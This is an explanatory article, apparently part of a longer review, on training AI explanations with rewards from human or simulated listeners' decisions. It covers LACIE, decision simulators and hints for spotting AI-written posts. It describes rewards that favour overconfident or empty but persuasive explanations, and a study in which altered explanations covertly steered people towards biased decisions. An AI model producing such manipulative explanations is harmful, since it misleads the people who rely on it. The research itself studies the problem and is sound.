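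The usual method is reinforcement learning. The system writes several explanations for the same case, a recipient makes a decision after reading each one, and a formula turns each decision into a score, called the reward. Training then makes explanations that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Before today's chatbots, *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) applied the same idea to a program that describes images, with a reward of 1 if a listener identifies the image correctly and −1 if not. The paper says the listener should ideally be a person, but it uses a model during training.

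Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, used a more graded version. Their system sees two AI-generated images and reasons in writing about which one people preferred. A second model, the listener, reads the reasoning without the final answer and gives a probability for each image. If p_correct is the listener's probability for the image people did prefer, the listener reward is:

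r = max(0, p_correct − 0.5)

The system receives a reward of 0.4 when the listener gives the correct image a 90 per cent probability, and no reward when that probability is 50 per cent or below. The researchers halve this reward and add it to one for answering correctly and another for using the right format.

On newer images, the listener reward raised the system's accuracy from about 72 to 76 per cent. The share of answers that contradicted the system's reasoning, as judged by another model, fell from 10.1 to 8.3 per cent. Gambashidze and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning helped people. They describe their aim as explanations that are "persuasive to an independent model".

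The formula also favours overconfidence. Suppose the system can determine only that the first image has a 60 per cent chance of being preferred. The table shows the average reward it would receive for bringing the listener to different levels of confidence that this image is preferred. For comparison, the last column uses the logarithm of p_correct as the reward.

| Listener's probability for the first image | Average listener reward | Average log reward |
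|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| **60%** | 0.06 | −0.67 |
| **90%** | 0.24 | −0.98 |
| **99%** | 0.29 | −1.85 |

The listener reward keeps rising as the listener becomes more certain, because it penalizes certainty about the wrong image no more than indecision. The log reward is highest when the listener is exactly as confident as the evidence justifies.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024) chose the log reward for this reason in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained a model to write paragraphs stating its confidence in each claim. A simulated reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question, and the model's reward was the log of the probability assigned to the true answer. The model's stated confidence became a better guide to its accuracy for human readers too, although the researchers had told those readers to ignore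 what they already knew.

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on whether the listener can complete a task, instead of on the listener's verdict. The listener, or receiver, is again a model. It gets the first 30 to 90 per cent of another model's reasoning on a mathematics problem and has to finish it, and the reward is 1 if it reaches the right answer. This transfer reward raised average accuracy on one set of problems from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent when the receiver came from the same family of models, but accuracy was only 74.0 per cent with a receiver from a different family.

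### When deference raises the score

All of these rewards depend on whether the recipient gets the right answer, and a recipient can do that by deferring to a good adviser. A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose a person adopts an AI's advice with probability d and otherwise decides alone. If the AI is right with probability p, and the person is right with probability h when deciding alone, then:

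Accuracy = dp + (1 − d)h

Let h, the person's accuracy when deciding alone, be 0.6, and suppose that an explanation with no useful information raises d, the share of cases in which the person follows the AI, from 0.4 to 0.6. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the person's overall accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.72. When the AI is wrong, however, the person can be right only by deciding alone, so accuracy in those cases falls from 0.36 to 0.24. If the AI is right only half the time, overall accuracy falls from 0.56 to 0.54.

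The change in accuracy is the change in d multiplied by (p − h). More deference therefore raises the score whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person has learned nothing about when to trust it. Replacing the stand-in with real people would not solve this, because deference would raise their average accuracy too, as it did in the dermatology experiment.

If a stand-in's d stays the same when it reads the empty explanation, its accuracy doesn't change. Training on its decisions then neither encourages nor discourages the explanation, even though it reduces people's correct decisions by a third when the AI's advice is wrong. If the stand-in does defer, as most of the models that judged explained answers did, training can either encourage or discourage the explanation. For example, a stand-in that is right 90 per cent of the time alone becomes less accurate by deferring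 to an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Training would then discourage an explanation that raises people's average accuracy. If the stand-in were less accurate than the AI, training would encourage the same explanation.

In the model, people adopt right and wrong advice equally often. An informative explanation would change that, for example by raising d to 0.5 when the advice is right and lowering it to 0.3 when it is wrong. The table compares this example with the empty explanation.

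| | Accuracy on right advice | Accuracy on wrong advice | Overall, AI right 50% | Overall, AI right 80% | Overall, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 76% | 36% | 56.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| **Empty but persuasive** | 84% | 24% | 54.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| **Informative** | 80% | 42% | 61.0% | 72.4% | 76.2% |

The two explanations get almost the same reward when the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and the empty explanation gets a higher reward when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. All these figures are invented, and real people don't defer at a fixed rate, but the pattern suggests that rewarding accuracy becomes a worse way to select informative explanations as the AI improves.

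One remedy is to penalize accepting a wrong answer more heavily. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the empty explanation would stop being worthwhile if each correct decision lost to wrong advice counted more than about 2.7 times as much as each one gained from right advice.

### Penalising accepted mistakes

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) built such a penalty into training. A speaker model answers trivia questions, and a listener model accepts or rejects each answer. The best outcomes are a correct answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects. Rejecting a correct answer is worse, and accepting a wrong one is worst. The speaker trains on pairs of its own answers to the same question, learning to prefer the one with the better outcome.

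The listener was supposed to judge only how confident a response sounded, but its prior knowledge tended to affect its judgments. The researchers therefore removed the answer from the response beforehand. This made the listener more like a person who doesn't know the answer and can rely only on the speaker's manner.

The training also helped people judge the model's answers. Five annotators judged answers the model gave before and after training, and the researchers excluded questions whose answers the annotators knew. Before training, the annotators accepted 31 of 37 correct answers and 32 of 42 wrong ones. After training, they accepted 30 of 37 correct answers but only 17 of 41 wrong ones. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discriminability, d′, rose from about 0.3 to 1.1) and accepted answers less readily (the decision criterion, c, rose from about −0.8 to −0.3).

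Some of this improvement may come from the model declining to answer. In an automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to about 25 per cent of questions, up from under 1 per cent before training, and "I don't know" is easy to reject. Five annotators are also too few to represent people in general. Still, the result shows that a model's decisions can be a useful signal for training explanations meant for people, if the model lacks the same knowledge as those people and the reward penalises accepted mistakes.

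### Learning from people's recorded decisions

Researchers can record what people choose and train a model to predict it, instead of asking a general-purpose model to decide. The trained model, called a decision simulator, takes a case and an explanation and estimates how likely people are to choose each option. If people defer to confident language, the simulator can learn that from the data.

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, collected such data from 272 people. The tasks were to judge whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. People saw the AI's recommendation and scores showing how much each feature or word supposedly contributed to it. The simulators correctly predicted 65 to 79 per cent of people's decisions, depending on the task.

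The researchers then used the simulators to produce new scores to steer people towards a chosen decision. The program started from random numbers and adjusted them until the simulator predicted that decision, with a penalty if the scores no longer added up in favour of the AI's recommendation. The scores therefore did not describe how the AI had reached its answer.

For the helpful version, the researchers combined the AI's prediction with people's independent judgements to get a more accurate answer, and steered people towards it. Compared with standard explanations, this significantly improved people's accuracy in three of the four tasks. For the harmful version, they steered people towards biased decisions, such as predicting high incomes for men and low ones for women. People's decisions became significantly less fair on at least one of two measures in three tasks. People did not rate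 the altered explanations as less transparent or useful than the standard ones in either version.

A simulator of human decisions can therefore capture a response that people don't notice in themselves. Whether this helps them depends on the target, because the same method can steer them towards the right answer or a prejudiced one.

### Training explanations for spotting AI-written posts

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a decision simulator to train the explaining model itself, and compared the simulator with a language-model stand-in. The task was to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. The human posts were 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. To make the AI posts, GPT-5.4 summarized each human post and then wrote a new post of about the same length from the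 summary.

Each explanation was a list of two to six hints beginning "Look for", such as "Look for em dashes", and gave no verdict. The researchers chose this format so that people would make their own decisions instead of anchoring on the AI's answer.

The experiment had three stages:

1. **Recording decisions.** Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, with hints from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. They were right 51.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance.
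2. **Building the simulator.** The researchers passed each post and its hints through the language model Qwen 3.6, and trained five small networks on its internal representation to predict how many people would answer "AI". The simulator averages their predictions.
3. **Training the explainer.** Another copy of Qwen 3.6 wrote eight sets of hints for each new post. The reward was the log of the simulator's probability that a person would answer correctly, with small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model.

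The simulator's predictions depended heavily on the hints. On unseen posts, its average error (log loss) was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version given only the post and 0.69 for always predicting 50 per cent. The post alone was therefore a weak predictor of people's choices. When two sets of hints for the same post led to different human accuracy, the simulator often identified the better set, scoring 64.1 per cent with half credit for ties. This rose to 72.4 per cent when the gap in accuracy was at least 25 percentage points. A perfect score was not possible because each set of hints had only about four human decisions.

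Shu and colleagues then tested the trained explainer on 1,277 people, who made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. Each person took part in one of seven conditions. The accuracy figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between posts.

| Hints | People | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on human decisions** | 325 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
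| **Trained on a language model's decisions** | 350 | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| **Trained on the explainer's own accuracy** | 326 | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| **Trained on human preferences** | 97 | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| **Untrained, prompted with good and bad examples** | 38 | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| **Untrained, plain prompt** | 60 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| **None** | 81 | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

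Training on human decisions gave the best result, 8.6 percentage points above the next condition, and the 95 per cent intervals for the two are far apart (62.2 to 65.3 and 53.5 to 56.8). Most of the advantage came from AI posts, on which people scored below 50 per cent with every other kind of hint.

The hints from the plain prompt had an effect similar to a trust cue. They made people more inclined to answer "human", which raised accuracy on human posts and, if anything, lowered it on AI posts. People's ability to tell the two kinds of post apart, measured as d′ for posts rather than for advice, was about 0.0 without hints, 0.1 with the plain prompt's hints, and 0.7 with the hints trained on human decisions.

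Shu and colleagues also collected 18,891 human choices between pairs of hints and used them to train an explainer to produce hints people would prefer. People chose its hints over the original ones 62.2 per cent of the time, but the preferred hints made people only 3.8 points more accurate than no hints.

### Why the language model was a poor stand-in

To train on a language model's decisions, Shu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with Qwen 3.6 in place of the volunteers. Qwen made the same number of decisions about the same posts, with the same original hints, and was right 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.3 per cent for people. The researchers suggest that the model could already recognise AI writing. If so, it had less need of the hints, and its decisions were little guide to which hints would help someone who couldn't recognise AI writing.

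This is a difference in knowledge, and it would have distorted training even if people and the model were equally inclined to defer. The experiment also never showed an AI recommendation, so nobody had one to accept or reject. The 8.6-point gap is good evidence that this stand-in was a poor substitute for people as a source of training data, but it does not show that it failed because it did not respond to explanations as people do.

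A stand-in that imitated people more closely might also have produced better results. Shu and colleagues say they prompted the model to act as a human decision-maker, but in the prompt they print, they only ask it to evaluate the post and answer "AI" or "Human". They don't tell it to imitate an ordinary reader or ignore specialist knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to hide the answer from their listener to deal with the same problem, but it would be harder to hide what a model can recognise in a writing style.

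Even this stand-in was of some use. Hints trained on its decisions gave people 55.2 per cent accuracy, five points more than no hints.

### Whether people judged better or followed the hints

Many hints implied a verdict, though none stated one. In one AI-written post, the writer claimed to be "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint could describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. Both descriptions fit the wording, just as "asymmetric" fit the harmless mole.

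Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the hints by the author they implied. For AI posts, 81.4 per cent of the hints trained on human decisions implied an AI, compared with under 40 per cent in every other condition. People tended to choose the author the hints implied. In the original data, they correctly identified 65.3 per cent of AI posts when the hints implied an AI and 37.3 per cent when the hints implied a person.

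These figures are enough to account for the trained explainer's success on AI posts. If people responded to its hints just as they had to the original ones, their expected accuracy would be:

0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% ≈ 60.1%

The observed figure was 60.8 per cent. People may therefore have simply followed hints that were right more often, without getting better at weighing evidence. This is only a consistency check, because the original hints weren't assigned to posts at random, and posts that read like AI writing may have attracted hints pointing to AI. But it suggests that the hints worked largely as unstated recommendations.

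If that is how the hints worked, simply giving people an answer might have worked better. When Shu and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 to classify posts itself, it was right 85.6 per cent of the time. By the formula for deference, people who adopted its answer in about 39 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest would also have been right 63.8 per cent of the time. None of the seven conditions showed people an answer, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the hints were better than giving the answer, or how a wrong answer would affect people's decisions.

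### How far the simulator's predictions held up

The simulator learned from people's reactions to the original hints, but it had to score hints that training had changed. Shu and colleagues checked its predictions against what people did in the final experiment.

| Hints | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on human decisions** | 71.2% | 63.7% |
| **Trained on a language model's decisions** | 55.1% | 55.1% |
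| **Trained on the explainer's own accuracy** | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| **Trained on human preferences** | 51.4% | 54.3% |

The simulator overestimated only the hints shaped by its own scores. It correctly ranked them first, but predicted a lead of 16.1 points over the next best, when the real lead was 8.6. Some shortfall is to be expected, because training favours whatever the simulator rates highly, including hints it overrates as well as those that really help. More training on the same simulator could widen the gap, so researchers would need to collect new human decisions on the new hints periodically.

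The comparison between conditions has weaknesses too. The participants were unpaid volunteers who could stop whenever they liked, and the groups ranged from 38 people to 350. The website didn't host all seven conditions at the same time, so people in different conditions may have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent. The two most important conditions had large groups of similar size, so the main result is more reliable than the comparisons with the small groups.

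Shu and colleagues also list the log reward as a limitation because it differs from accuracy, which they wanted to improve. If the explainer can tell only that a post has a 60 per cent chance of being AI-written, average accuracy is highest when the hints convince everyone that it is, but the log reward is highest when they convince 60 per cent of people. The log reward therefore discourages the most one-sided hints and may lower accuracy, though the researchers haven't yet tested how much difference this makes.

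### Political speeches and simulated users

The method also worked on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Shu and colleagues trained a new simulator on 11,615 decisions from 2,413 people, then tested the resulting hints on 300 new speeches. The 480 people in the final experiment were right 50.7 per cent of the time without hints, 51.2 per cent with hints from an untrained model prompted with good and bad examples, and 61.7 per cent with the trained hints. The first result is therefore unlikely to be specific to AI-written posts. But the second experiment had no hints trained on a language model's decisions, so the comparison between human and model training data still comes from one task.

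Research on chatbots provides some independent support for using human data. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same assistant in conversation with different simulated users. One was a language model told to play a person, and another was a model trained on what real people had written to chatbots. In both cases, the reward came from model judges' scores of the conversations.

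The researchers then asked 283 people to do a writing task while choosing between replies from two assistants. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained on real users' language 58.1 per cent of the time. Using a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve results on an automated benchmark, but using a larger model trained on human data did, so a more capable stand-in is not necessarily more realistic. However, this study measured which replies people liked, and the experiment on AI-written posts showed that people can prefer explanations that do little to help them.

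Two other studies compared simulated users with real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave the same 165 tasks to 31 language models and 451 people, and found that the models were more cooperative, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the AI agent higher. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept deliberating 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for real customers. Neither study tested explanations, but a sales pitch, like an explanation, is an attempt to change someone's decision, and the simulated customers were least realistic in how they responded to it.
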